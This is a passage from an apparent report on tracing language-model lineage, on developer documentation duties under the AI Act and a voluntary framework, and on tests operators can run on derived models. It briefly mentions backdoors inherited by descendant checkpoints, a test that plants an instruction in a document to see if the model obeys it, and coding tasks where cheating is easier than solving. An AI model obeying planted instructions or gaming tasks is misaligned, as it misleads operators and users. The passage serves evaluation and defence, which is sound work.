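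Similar DNA is weak evidence of similar character. In theory the definition covers every possible prompt, but the 600 questions used to measure it came from six tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge. Two models built on the same base could answer nearly all of them alike and still differ in what they refuse. Adding a few questions about character wouldn't help much, because the measure sums squared differences over all the answers. A complete change in six of the 600 answers counts the same as a change one-tenth as large in every answer.

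The distance between two models is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, address this by measuring how probable each model finds examples from different training tasks. For two models *f* and *m*, they calculate

```
gain from f to m on a task = average over examples of
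      ( log probability per token in m  −  log probability per token in f )
```

Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's examples, and models later derived from it tend to keep the increase. Suppose an operator fine-tunes a base model on law, and another operator fine-tunes the result on medicine. The final model should show gains on both subjects over the base model, but only on medicine over the law model. Going from the final model back to the law model gives a loss on medicine, which indicates that the final model descends from the law model. The method scores every possible parent and child this way and chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

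On 25 small model trees, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the team used the actual training examples, compared with 13% to 17% for guessing. Because it gets about a quarter of the parents wrong, it can help an investigator decide where to look, but it would be poor proof that a company had broken a licence. It also assumes that the investigator knows the original model and all the training tasks, that no intermediate model is missing, and that nobody has merged two models. A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a specified model might meet these conditions, but someone investigating an anonymous product probably wouldn't.

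A family tree of models helps identify faults to test for. If researchers find a backdoor in a checkpoint, the models built from it are the obvious ones to check next. But even a perfect tree wouldn't show that two models share a character. For example, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct have the same base but refuse different requests.

### What developers should document

Unless an exemption applies, the AI Act requires a model's provider to tell operators about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and technical requirements. According to the European Commission, the provider must also describe the type and origin of its training and testing data and how it selected that data. An operator could use this information to guess at inherited traits, such as a pro-government bias from state media. But the Commission's list doesn't include measurements of how the model behaves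 after further training.

Tse and colleagues go further for open models near the frontier of capability, though their framework is voluntary. They recommend that developers publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. In the model card, developers should disclose whether the model reasons at length before answering, whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final reply, and what risk remains. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers evaluate a range of possible derivatives, including ones that an attacker has fine-tuned, and report the greater uncertainty in risk estimates for open weights.

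A developer shouldn't assume that old results hold for a new version. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. Tendencies measured across derivatives also need retesting after such changes, because a sample of one version's derivatives provides little evidence about the next version's.

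Their framework focuses on misuse and accidents, and most of its examples involve dangerous capabilities. They also warn that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products. But a developer could follow most of the framework without checking whether its model's political answers or tendency to flatter persist after ordinary adaptation. Operators would learn more from published results of fine-tuning on ordinary business data.

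### Tests an operator has to run itself

The developer can't test a product that doesn't exist yet, and only the operator knows the final combination of data, instructions and users. Câmara proposes eight tests that a buyer can run without the weights. They include comparing a vendor's account of the model's origin with public files, hiding an instruction in a document to see whether the model obeys it, and asking the same business question in ten fresh sessions. None of them measures flattery or political positions, so an operator concerned with character needs to add some:

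- **Compare the derivative with its starting checkpoint.** Use the same varied questions for both, in every language the product will support.
- **Test the finished product.** Use its real name, system prompt and hosting service. Câmara recommends repeating the tests if the route to the model changes.
- **Imitate the training data.** Include prompts that resemble the training examples, in case they trigger behaviour that ordinary questions miss.
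- **Give the model a job as well as questions.** A coding agent, for example, needs tasks in which cheating would be easier than solving the problem.
- **Hold long conversations.** This matters most for products that will discuss users' distress or beliefs.
- **Repeat the important questions many times.** Ten clean sessions rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 sessions without a failure, and the operator has to start again after retraining the model.
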